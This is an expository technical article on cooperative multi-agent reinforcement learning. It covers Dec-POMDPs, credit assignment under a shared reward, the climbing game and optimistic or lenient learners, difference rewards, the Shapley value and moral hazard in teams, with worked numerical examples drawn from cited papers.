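# Credit assignment and coordination among AI components that share one reward

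## Many learners, one reward: the setting

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same environment. In the cooperative branch of the field, they all receive the same team reward, which scores what they did together. This arrangement began with simulated robots and games and is now also used in language-model systems. *COSAC* (2026), for example, treats pipelines of language models and tool-using agents as teams whose members act in a fixed order and share one reward.

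*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) gives an early example, a small soccer game used to test a learning method. Two learners play on a six-by-five grid against one opponent with a fixed strategy. At each step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays put or passes. It knows only who has the ball and what occupies the four cells next to it. The game ends when the ball lands in a goal, and both learners receive the same reward, +1 or −1.

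Suppose the team scores after thirty steps. Each learner receives a reward of +1 and has to work out which of its actions to take more often. This is hard partly because the move that led to the goal may have come long before it. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) compares this to checkers, where the winner cannot easily tell which moves won the game and which were mistakes that happened not to matter.

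Even if a learner knew which time step earned the reward, it would still not know which agent's action earned it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of two agents gathering resources on a grid, where each resource adds one point to the shared reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks one up. The team reward is positive, so A's training reinforces walking away. Credit over time and credit between agents are closely related. Agogino and Tumer show that one can rewrite a single agent's sequence of decisions as a one-step problem for a team, with one team member stationed at every state. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, a learner faces both problems at once.

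Coordination is a separate problem from credit assignment. In another game from Peshkin and colleagues, the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team 5 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick action a or action b at the same time. If they match, the team gets 10; if not, it loses 10. Matching on a is as good as matching on b, so an agent that understood its own effect on the score perfectly would still not know which to pick. If its partner picks a and b equally often, each action gives an average reward of zero, and better credit assignment does not help the agent choose between them.

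### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by the following elements, illustrated here with the soccer game.

- A finite set of agents. In the soccer game these are the two learners; the opponent never changes its strategy and so counts as part of the environment.
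- A set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state. A soccer state consists of the three players' positions and the holder of the ball, which makes about 73,000 possibilities.
- A set of actions for each agent. Six actions each make 36 joint actions.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action.
- A reward function, which assigns one number to a state and a joint action. The whole team receives that number, and this alone makes the problem cooperative.
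- A set of observations for each agent. A soccer player can distinguish at most 243 situations: three possible ball holders, and three possible contents for each of four neighbouring cells.
- An observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to.
- A horizon, meaning the number of steps until the end, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses one or the other.

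Thousands of states look the same to a single player, so remembering past steps usually helps. An agent's local history, written $h_i$, is the record of its own actions and observations so far, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all the agents' policies. Its quality is the expected team return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the team reward at step $t$. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. Only the training algorithm uses the reward. The policies don't take it as input, so a trained team can act where no reward is available.

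Separate policies cannot do everything that one central policy can. Peshkin and colleagues give an example in which the ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. Two agents that choose the drink and the food independently, at those same rates, will serve a mismatched meal 18% of the time. This matters less when the goal is only to maximise return, because every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy without any randomness. But agents with separate policies can never use each other's observations.

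### From a shared reward to an update

Most methods begin by estimating values from experience. A state value, V, is the return the team can expect from a given state onwards if it follows its current policies. An action value, Q, is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action next and follows those policies afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, picks the action with the highest estimated Q.

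Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let $\psi_i$ stand for the adjustable parameters of agent i's policy, for instance the weights of a neural network. The direction in which to change them is

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\big(G_t - b(h_{i,t})\big)\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k .$$

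The gradient of the logarithm is the change that would make the action just taken more likely. $G_t$ is the return the team collected from that step on. Actions followed by high returns therefore become more likely as the update repeats over many episodes.

The term b is the baseline, which the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise. If the team nearly always scores between 90 and 100, knowing that an action led to a score 3 above the usual is more useful than knowing that it led to 98. The baseline does not change the expected update as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline's contribution, which is a constant times that sum, is also zero.

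A common baseline is a learned estimate of V. When training uses this estimate to judge actions, the estimate is called the critic and the policy is called the actor. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in the same situation. A critic can approximate the advantage after a single step, as $r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{i,t+1}) - \hat V(h_{i,t})$, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the episode to end.

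In the formula, every agent has its own history, action and parameters, but $G_t$ is the same for all of them, which creates the credit problem. Agogino and Tumer point out that an agent that raises a shared reward has by definition helped the team, but that the reward's signal-to-noise ratio worsens as the team grows. In a team of ten whose contributions add up and vary equally and independently, one agent's choices account for a tenth of the variance in the score, and the rest is noise to that agent.

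Although this gradient is noisy, Peshkin and colleagues proved that if every agent follows it on its own, the steps are identical to those of a central algorithm that adjusts all the policies together. This holds because the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each agent's parameters appear in only one term. In the soccer game, two separate gradient learners clearly outplayed a central Q-learner that received both players' partial views. They had also learned to work together, as their results against two of the three opponents were worse without the pass action.

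The guarantee covers only local optima, which are joint policies that no small change improves. In the matching game, suppose the second agent picks action a with a probability between 25% and 75%. The risky branch is then worth at most 5 to the first agent, so it does at least as well by taking the safe branch. Once it always does so, the second agent's choice has no effect, and that agent has no incentive to commit to one action. In the experiment, gradient learners moved towards this local optimum, but in all ten runs they escaped it and reached a return near 10. It helped that their policy format never lets a probability reach exactly zero. In informal soccer trials, the learners did worse against larger teams. When they faced more than two aggressive opponents and a defender, they mostly ran to their own goal and stayed there.

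### Partners that keep changing

If the other agents kept their policies fixed, each learner could treat them as part of the environment and would face an ordinary single-agent problem. But they are learning too, so the value of an action can change even when the state and the rules stay the same. In the matching game, when the partner chooses action a 80% of the time, a is worth +6 and b is worth −6. After some updates, the partner may choose b 80% of the time instead, which makes a worth −6 and b worth +6. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

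How much harm agents cause by learning at the same time depends on the method. Gradient learners that update together on the same episodes are all improving the same function, so they keep their local convergence guarantee. Independent Q-learners have no such guarantee. Amato notes that they may never converge, and that it is still unknown which assumptions would make them converge, although they often perform well anyway. Deep Q-learning normally stores past episodes and trains on random samples of them, but in a team this means each agent learns from different episodes. Some early multi-agent methods stopped storing episodes because results were better without them. A later fix was to have all agents sample the same episodes and time steps, which they can do without communicating if they agree on random seeds beforehand.

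Agents can also take turns learning, with one updating its policy while the rest keep theirs fixed. This leads to a local optimum, but the agents need some agreement on whose turn it is. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, goes further. The model learns to act as an orchestrator that splits a task among sub-agents, which stay frozen while it trains. It receives their answers as observations from the environment. The report gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, ambiguous credit and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous because the final answer can be correct even when some sub-agents did badly, or wrong even when some did well. Freezing deals with both problems, but the sub-agents learn nothing from working in the team.

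### Three training regimes

Methods also differ in the information they assume is available to the training algorithm and to each agent when it acts. Amato sorts them into three regimes on this basis.

| Regime | Information in training | Information when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Central training and execution | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the team reward | All agents' histories, through a central controller |
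| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | All of the same, and possibly the true state | The agent's own history |
| Fully separate training and execution | One agent's own history, actions and observations, and the team reward | The agent's own history |

Central control turns the team into a single agent that chooses every member's action. It needs fast and reliable communication at every step, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. It also falls outside the definition of a Dec-POMDP, which requires a separate policy for each agent.

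CTDE is the most common regime. It suits agents that are trained in a simulator, where the designer can observe everything, and then deployed where the agents cannot. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He counts any method whose training uses something the agents will lack later, such as a partner's policy or a shared estimate of the team's value.

Fully separate training is the only choice when agents must learn while deployed, without a central training phase. It assumes the least information, but most of its methods implicitly require all agents to run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same events. The equivalence between separate and joint gradients depends on this assumption. Agents built by different makers and updated on different schedules can't be expected to satisfy it.

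### How hard the problem is

Even with central training, finding the best policy for each agent is hard. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000; journal version 2002), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman studied a central planner that has a complete model of the problem and plans for agents that later act on their own observations. They proved that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) with as few as two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Provably, then, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, and the worst-case running time is most likely doubly exponential.

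The proof builds a game out of a tiling puzzle. Chance picks two positions on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. To avoid the penalty for every pair of positions, the agents must work out a complete, consistent tiling beforehand, which is very hard. The difficulty comes from agents acting separately on private information, and it remains however much a central planner knows during planning. With three or more agents, the result holds even if their observations together reveal the whole state.

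Dec-Tiger, a standard toy problem, illustrates how quickly the number of joint policies grows with the number of steps. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes two agents standing before two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent has three actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can encounter 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories and needs an action for each, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million joint policies. With four steps the pair has about 2 × 10¹⁴, and with five about 4 × 10²⁹. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) compared solvers on this problem at horizons of three and four steps.

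These are worst cases, and some restricted problems are easier. If every agent can see the full state, a central solution can be split into separate policies with no loss. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that the problem is NP-complete if the agents' observations jointly determine the state and neither their transitions nor their observations affect one another. That is still hard, but far less hard than the general case. Methods that handle teams of useful size generally either assume much of this structure or give up any guarantee about the quality of their answers. Most learning methods give up the guarantee. Their designers aim for a good local optimum and rely on experiments to show how good it is, so the choice of test problems matters a lot.

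All of this assumes that the agents receive the same reward. In many real systems, the components have different tasks or owners and share at most a limit on the total harm or risk they may cause. A team of robots under one safety budget has such a limit as well as a team reward, but components with their own objectives may share only the limit. Total harm is like a team reward in that it is a single quantity that depends on what every agent did, so one can ask which agent used up the limit and when. But without a common return, separate learners have no single function to maximize together. Which parts of these methods still apply when components share a limit on harm but not a reward?

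## The climbing game: why learners settle for a poor joint choice

The climbing game has two agents and a single step, with no hidden information and no delay before the reward, so it lacks most of what makes a Dec-POMDP hard. Separate learners still usually fail at it. Claus and Boutilier (1998) used it in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* to study how agents learn to coordinate over many rounds. In each round, agents A and B each pick one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the cell for that pair of actions.

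| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best cell, (a0, b0), pays 11. If one agent aims for it while the other plays its middle action, both lose 30. The third actions, a2 and b2, never lead to a loss. The cells that pay 11 and 7 are the two Nash equilibria, where neither agent gains by changing only its own action.

### From random play to a payoff of 7

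An independent Q-learner keeps one payoff estimate per action. Each time it takes an action, it moves that action's estimate a little towards the payoff it receives: Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. At first the partner's choices are close to random, so each estimate moves towards the average payoff in its action's row or column.

| Action | Average for agent A | Average for agent B |
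|---|---|---|
| First (a0, b0) | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
| Second (a1, b1) | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 |
| Third (a2, b2) | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 |

Both agents come to prefer their third action and soon play (a2, b2) most of the time, for a payoff of 5. When B occasionally tries b1, the payoff is 6. B needs a number of these trials to offset the early losses of 30, but it eventually switches to b1. A can then get 7 from a1 instead of 6 from a2, so after some experiments A switches too. Claus and Boutilier's plots show this sequence, and their agents stayed at (a1, b1) once they reached it.

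The agents can get from there to 11 only if both switch in the same round. If A alone switches, the payoff is −30 for a0 and 6 for a2. If B alone switches, it is −30 for b0 and 0 for b2. If each agent explores 10% of the time, choosing evenly among its three actions, they both play their first action in only one round out of 900 on average. When A tries a0, B nearly always plays b1, so the average payoff is −27.6. If B plays only b0 and b1, a0 becomes A's best action only when B plays b0 more than about 77% of the time.

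Policy-gradient learners at first move the same way. Under random play, the average payoff over all nine cells is −3.44, so for agent A the advantage of a0 is −2.89 and that of a2 is +7.11. The first update therefore makes a0 less likely, even if the agent computes the gradient exactly. A central algorithm would not avoid this, because Peshkin and colleagues showed that separate gradient learners take the same steps as a central one.

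Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for a worse equilibrium that arises because each agent's part in it does better against arbitrary partner actions. They add that it needs at least three actions per agent, which is easy to check for a random partner. Suppose each agent has two actions, the best cell has reward M, and the other equilibrium has reward m. The reward is x if only the row agent plays its part in the best cell, and y if only the column agent does. The averages mislead the row agent only if y + m > M + x, and the column agent only if x + m > M + y. Both cannot be true, because adding them gives m > M, and M is the best reward. Test games with two actions per agent can therefore fail to show the problem.

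### Why knowing the payoffs does not help

An independent learner observes only its own action and the payoff. Claus and Boutilier compared it with a joint-action learner, which also observes its partner's action. A joint-action learner estimates a value for each of the nine cells and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It rates a0 by averaging the three values in that row, weighted by the partner's observed frequencies.

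A joint-action learner rates an action at roughly the value that an independent learner reaches by averaging its payoffs. Given a perfect payoff table, it rates a0 at −6.33 against a random partner and at −30 against a partner that has settled on b1. The table includes the payoff of 11 for (a0, b0), but that entry affects the learner's choice only if B already plays b0 often. Two agents that reasoned about the table, and expected each other to do the same, could choose (a0, b0) immediately, but these learners respond only to past behaviour.

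The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. In a game with two actions each, where agents get 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners over 100 trials. Claus and Boutilier also tested a penalty game with three actions each. It pays 10 when both agents play their first action or both play their third, 2 when both play their second, and a penalty k when one plays its first and the other its third. All other combinations pay 0. If the partner chooses at random, the second action has the highest average payoff when k is below −8. As the penalty grew, joint-action learners reached a payoff of 10 less often, and independent learners showed the same general pattern.

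Claus and Boutilier also argued that in repeated games like these, both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium, provided that they keep trying every action while gradually exploring less. But it can be the equilibrium with a reward of 7, and convergence can be slow, especially for joint-action learners. Suppose B has played b2 a thousand times and then switches to b1 for good. A rates a1 above a2 only when it estimates that B plays b1 more than five-sixths of the time, so if it weights all past rounds equally, it will need 5,000 further rounds to change its ranking. Early experiments with beliefs based only on recent rounds gave better results.

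Joint-action learners can do better if they use their extra knowledge differently. Claus and Boutilier tried rating each action by the best payoff it could bring, multiplied by the estimated chance that the partner would play the matching action. In the penalty game with k = −10, agents using this rule reached a payoff of 10 every time. Agents that rated actions by an equal mix of best and expected payoff did too, and they lost less reward while learning. Using the best payoff alone worked badly because the game has two best cells and the agents kept aiming for different ones.

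CTDE methods often give the critic information about all agents. For the climbing game, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a critic which values joint actions gives the same expected policy gradient as separate critics. The joint critic can correctly value (a0, b0) at 11, but A's update still averages over B's current policy. Some methods that split the team's value between agents, such as QMIX, also have trouble with this kind of payoff table.

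### Optimistic learners

Most of the losses of 30 happen because a partner is exploring or has not yet learned, so an agent might do better to ignore them. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an agent raises an estimate when it sees a better outcome and never lowers it. In the climbing game, A's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose their first action and get 11. To handle games with several equally good combinations, each agent also keeps its current choice until it finds something strictly better, so the agents stay with the first good combination they find. This method provably finds an optimal joint policy if all agents see the full state and the environment has no randomness.

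Optimistic learning fails when rewards are random. Suppose (a1, b1) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so that its average is still 7. Once an optimistic agent has seen the 14, it permanently rates its second action at 14 and its first at 11, so both agents play (a1, b1) and collect 7 on average. An agent can't tell from a single reward of 0 whether the cause was bad luck or its partner's choice.

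Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. It uses one learning rate, α, when a payoff is better than expected and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and let the partner play at random in the original game. The estimate for a0 then settles around the value at which upward and downward steps balance:

$$0.1\,(11 - Q) = 0.01\,\big[(Q + 30) + (Q - 0)\big], \qquad Q \approx 6.67 .$$

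The same calculation gives 3.33 for a1 and 5.42 for a2, so A now prefers a0. B also prefers its first action.

However, the ratio between the two rates is hard to choose. With a ratio of ten, agents that play the coin-toss version of (a1, b1) for a while value it at about 12.7, which is more than the 11 they could get elsewhere, so they have no reason to leave. This estimate falls below 11 only if the ratio is under about 3.7, but against a random partner in the original game, A prefers a0 only if the ratio is above 7.

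Lenient learning reduces an agent's optimism over time. Each action has a temperature that falls whenever the agent uses it, and while the temperature is high, the agent ignores most disappointing payoffs. With Wei and Luke's default settings, an agent learns from about 2% of these payoffs at first and about 95% after 1,000 uses of the action. By then the partner's choices have usually stabilized, so the remaining variation in payoffs is more likely to be real noise.

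Wei and Luke tested these methods on the original climbing game and on two noisy versions with the same average payoffs. They tuned each method for each game and counted how many of 10,000 runs ended at the best cell.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Partly random payoffs | Fully random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
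| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The earlier paper *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) reported similar results. Independent Q-learning succeeded in 16% of runs with fixed payoffs. Distributed Q-learning's success rate fell from 100% to 7% when payoffs were partly random. Hysteretic learning's rate fell to 82% with partly random payoffs and to 0% when all payoffs were random. The exact rates depend heavily on tuning. Changing a single setting of the exploration schedule could make ordinary Q-learning fail where it had succeeded.

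Lenient learning converges more slowly than greedier methods, and it depends on its starting estimates. If they are too high, the agent ignores nearly everything it sees until the temperature drops. Wei and Luke start from the lowest possible payoff, which the designer must then know. Amato points out that under partial observability the method needs a temperature for every combination of history and action, and there are soon too many to maintain. Wei and Luke also cite earlier work in which lenient learners struggled when their partners used a different algorithm. This difficulty is related to the conventions that partners develop in the card game Hanabi.

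Agents that find the best cell may not stay there. If A has learned that a0 is worth 11 and B then tries b1 once, an ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts A's estimate to 6.9. In one of Wei and Luke's runs with random payoffs, agents that kept exploring abandoned the best cell after about 2,500 steps and moved to the third actions. Wei and Luke reduced such losses by making agents stop exploring below a certain temperature. This disruption is more frequent in larger teams. If ten agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one of them is exploring in 65% of rounds.

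Agents can also separate noise from a partner's behaviour by changing policies slowly. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, agents estimate the value of their current policies on a fast timescale and search for better policies on a slower one. When every agent sees the full state, this method provably converges to the team's optimum, even if the environment is random and no agent sees the others' actions. Amato's statement that no multi-agent learning algorithm is known to guarantee a global optimum is therefore too broad for cases like this one.

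The problem also occurs in larger tasks with neural networks. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that lenient networks were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the optimal policy in a task where agents transport an object together for random rewards. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found relative overgeneralisation in both value-based and policy-gradient methods. They overcame severe cases by first training agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transferring what the agents had learned to the original task. This requires a designer who can change the reward during training.

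### Unlucky samples

Separate learners can also miss the best equilibrium when its action has the higher average reward. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Both get 12 if they choose A and 2 if they choose B. If they choose differently, the agent that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so learners should move towards A.

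Suppose the agents play four rounds before updating. One happens to play A, B, A, B and the other B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions equally often, but they have never matched, so A appears to be worth 0 and B to be worth 6. Both agents therefore move the wrong way. Two agents choosing at random will choose different actions in all four rounds one time in 16, so this isn't rare.

Corrado and Hanna's remedy, a CTDE method called CoSER, uses a central controller to choose the agents' actions while they gather training data. The controller favours combinations that have come up less often than expected under the current policies. Compared with ordinary sampling, CoSER raised success rates by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a boulder-pushing task and 10 in a food-gathering task.

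More representative samples would not help learners in the original climbing game, because even the true average payoffs lead them to a poor choice. Corrado and Hanna therefore changed the payoffs of their climbing game, and reduced the penalties in the boulder and food tasks, so that the expected gradient pointed towards the best outcome from the start. CoSER must also control all agents during data collection and track their joint actions, which makes it hard to use with large teams.

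## Difference rewards: paying each agent for its effect on the team

Learners in the climbing game choose badly even when they know the true average payoffs. In a large team, an agent may not even learn those averages, because variation in the other agents' contributions makes the effect of its own hard to detect. Suppose each of 100 agents independently adds either +1 or −1 to the team reward. The other 99 agents' total contribution has a standard deviation of √99, or about 10, while the agent's own choice shifts the reward by only 1 in either direction. The agent would need to try each action about 200 times before the expected difference in average reward reached two standard errors.

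A difference reward removes this noise by comparing what the team earned with what it would have earned without the agent. Let $G(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the team reward when agent i takes action $a_i$ and the others take the actions $a_{-i}$, and let $c_i$ be a default for agent i, such as standing still or being absent. Then

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

If agent i switches to another action $a_i'$ while the others keep theirs, the second term stays the same and cancels:

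$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

An agent that raises its difference reward raises the team reward by the same amount. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 contributions appear in both terms of $D_i$ and cancel. If the default contributes 0, $D_i$ is exactly +1 or −1, and one trial of each action is enough. In general, every part of G that does not depend on agent i cancels. Some noise remains if other agents' actions change how much agent i's action is worth.

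The subtracted term is a baseline, so it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. For the same reason, difference rewards do not help in the climbing game. Against a random partner, they shift the average rewards of A's three actions by the same amount, so a2 still looks best.

### The bar experiment

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem. In the original problem, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes it, each agent decides every night whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. In the 1999 version, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors adds $\varphi(x) = x\,e^{-x/6}$ to the team reward. This function peaks at 2.21 with six visitors and is close to zero when the bar is empty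 or packed.

There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week. The best arrangement earns 13.24 by sending six agents to each of six nights and overcrowding the seventh with the other 132.

The agents were independent learners much like Claus and Boutilier's, and each kept a reward estimate for each night. The experiment compared three ways of rewarding an agent that had picked a night with x visitors.

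| Rule | Agent's reward | Team reward in a typical run at week 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Sum of φ over all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Equal division | φ(x)/x | 3.25 |
| Difference reward | φ(x) − φ(x − 1) | 13.05 |

Agents with the full team reward eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The gap also widened as the team grew, because adding agents made the team reward harder to learn from but had no appreciable effect on learning from difference rewards. An agent with a difference reward also needs less information, since it only has to know the attendance on its own night.

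Equal division led to poor results that got worse over time. In the best arrangement, an agent on a good night receives 0.37 under equal division and an agent on the packed night receives almost nothing, so agents move from the packed night to the good nights and spoil them, until every night has 24 agents. Under difference rewards, each of the six agents on a good night receives 0.034. A seventh agent that joined them from the packed night would receive −0.027, which is worse than the roughly zero it gets by staying.

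Wolpert and colleagues call a set of rewards factored if a change in an agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's. They call a reward learnable to the extent that it responds to the agent's own choices more than to everyone else's. The team reward is perfectly factored but hard to learn from. In the bar problem, the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

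The two-line proof covers a single step. Over many steps, an agent's action also changes what the others later see and do. If the algorithm replaces only that one action, the subtracted term still depends on the original action and the proof no longer applies. Wolpert and colleagues therefore replace everything the action influenced with fixed values, and prove that the resulting rewards are factored. The altered history need not be one that could have happened, so nobody has to simulate how the other agents would have responded. But the method requires the formula for G and a good estimate of what each action influenced.

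The proof allows any choice of default. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) proposed an "aristocrat utility", which subtracts an average over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of one default. They reported better results than with their earlier rewards. COMA's critic later used the same kind of average.

### Why sharing out the total fails

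Equal division pays out exactly what the team earns, and its failure is one case of a general problem. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams of self-interested members whose individual effort nobody can observe. Each of n members chooses an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$. Pay can depend only on output x, which rises with everyone's effort. A sharing rule pays member i $s_i(x)$, and the payments always sum to x. Under standard smoothness and curvature assumptions, no such rule makes the efficient efforts, which maximise output minus total cost, a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out this result and completes the proof.

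When everyone works at the efficient level, a member who slacks off enough to lower output by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least ε. But nobody can see who slacked off, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much, or nε in total. It cannot do this, because the payments must sum to output, which has fallen by only ε.

Suppose a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, and effort $a_i$ costs member $i$ $a_i^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 per member. If n members share the output equally, each keeps only 1/n of what extra effort produces and therefore chooses an effort of 1/n. Two members then achieve 75% of the best possible surplus, and ten achieve 19%.

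Border shows that the problem disappears if the team may throw money away. In the two-member example, suppose each member receives 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs each member 0.5, so neither gains by working less. The scheme pays out only 1.2 of the 2 produced, and Holmström saw a role for an owner outside the team in administering such a scheme. A coordination problem remains. If one member does nothing, the other would have to put in effort costing 2 to earn 0.6, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium.

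A training algorithm can give out any total amount of reward, because the rewards are not money. If each of n agents receives the full team reward, the total given out is n times that reward. A difference reward subtracts from each agent's copy an amount that the agent's own action cannot change, so the agent still gains the full value of any improvement it makes. Difference rewards need not add up to the team reward. In the best bar arrangement, they total about 1.2, while the team reward is 13.2. They also avoid Holmström's other restriction, that only total output is visible, because the algorithm uses the individual actions to compute them.

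### Redundant rovers and the Shapley value

Much of the later work on difference rewards uses a problem from Agogino and Tumer, in which a team of rovers earns points by observing sites. Suppose rovers A and B both observe a site worth 10, which counts only once, and rover C observes a site worth 4. The team earns 14. It would still earn 14 without A, because B observes the same site, so A's difference reward is 0. B's is also 0, and C's is 4.

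These numbers can seem unfair, since someone had to watch the first site. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total differently. Let v(S) be what a coalition S, meaning any subset of the team, would earn. Agent i's share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where N is the full team of n agents. This is what agent i adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Rover A adds 10 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its share is 5. B's share is also 5 and C's is 4. With absence as the default, the difference reward considers only the orders in which the agent joins last.

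The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team plays two games and adds up the rewards, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

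Now suppose there is an unwatched site worth 3. The team would gain if either redundant rover moved there. These are the signals that rover A receives while B and C stay in place:

| Signal to rover A | A stays with B | A moves to the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 14 | 17 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 |

If rover A maximises its Shapley value, it stays put, which lowers the team's score by 3 points. A and B are credited with 5 points each, but B would receive all 10 if A left, so A's 5 come at B's expense. The efficiency axiom causes this by requiring the agents' rewards to sum to the team reward, G. Suppose each of two agents receives G plus a term that only the other can change, so that when an agent changes its action, its reward and G change by the same amount. The two rewards can sum to G only if G is a sum of separate parts, each depending on one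 agent, and then there is no interaction to assign credit for.

The difference reward gives each redundant rover the right incentive as long as only one of them moves. If A and B both go to the new site, the team's score falls from 14 to 7. Moving is better for A only if B moves less than 3/13 of the time, or about 23%. The rovers still have to coordinate on which of them goes.

Difference rewards are also uninformative when a task needs several agents at once. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a rover problem in which a site counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it simultaneously, and the reward arrives at the end of the episode. If a site worth 10 needs two rovers, a rover waiting there alone has a difference reward of 0, the same as if it had left. Once a second rover arrives, each receives 10.

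Computing either signal requires rewards for situations that did not occur. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with as many landmarks as rovers. With exact difference rewards, the rovers learned good policies at every team size. When the algorithm estimated the reward function with a neural network, it did equally well with three rovers but worse in larger teams, as did COMA. A network can fit the rewards in its training data and still mispredict the hypothetical ones.

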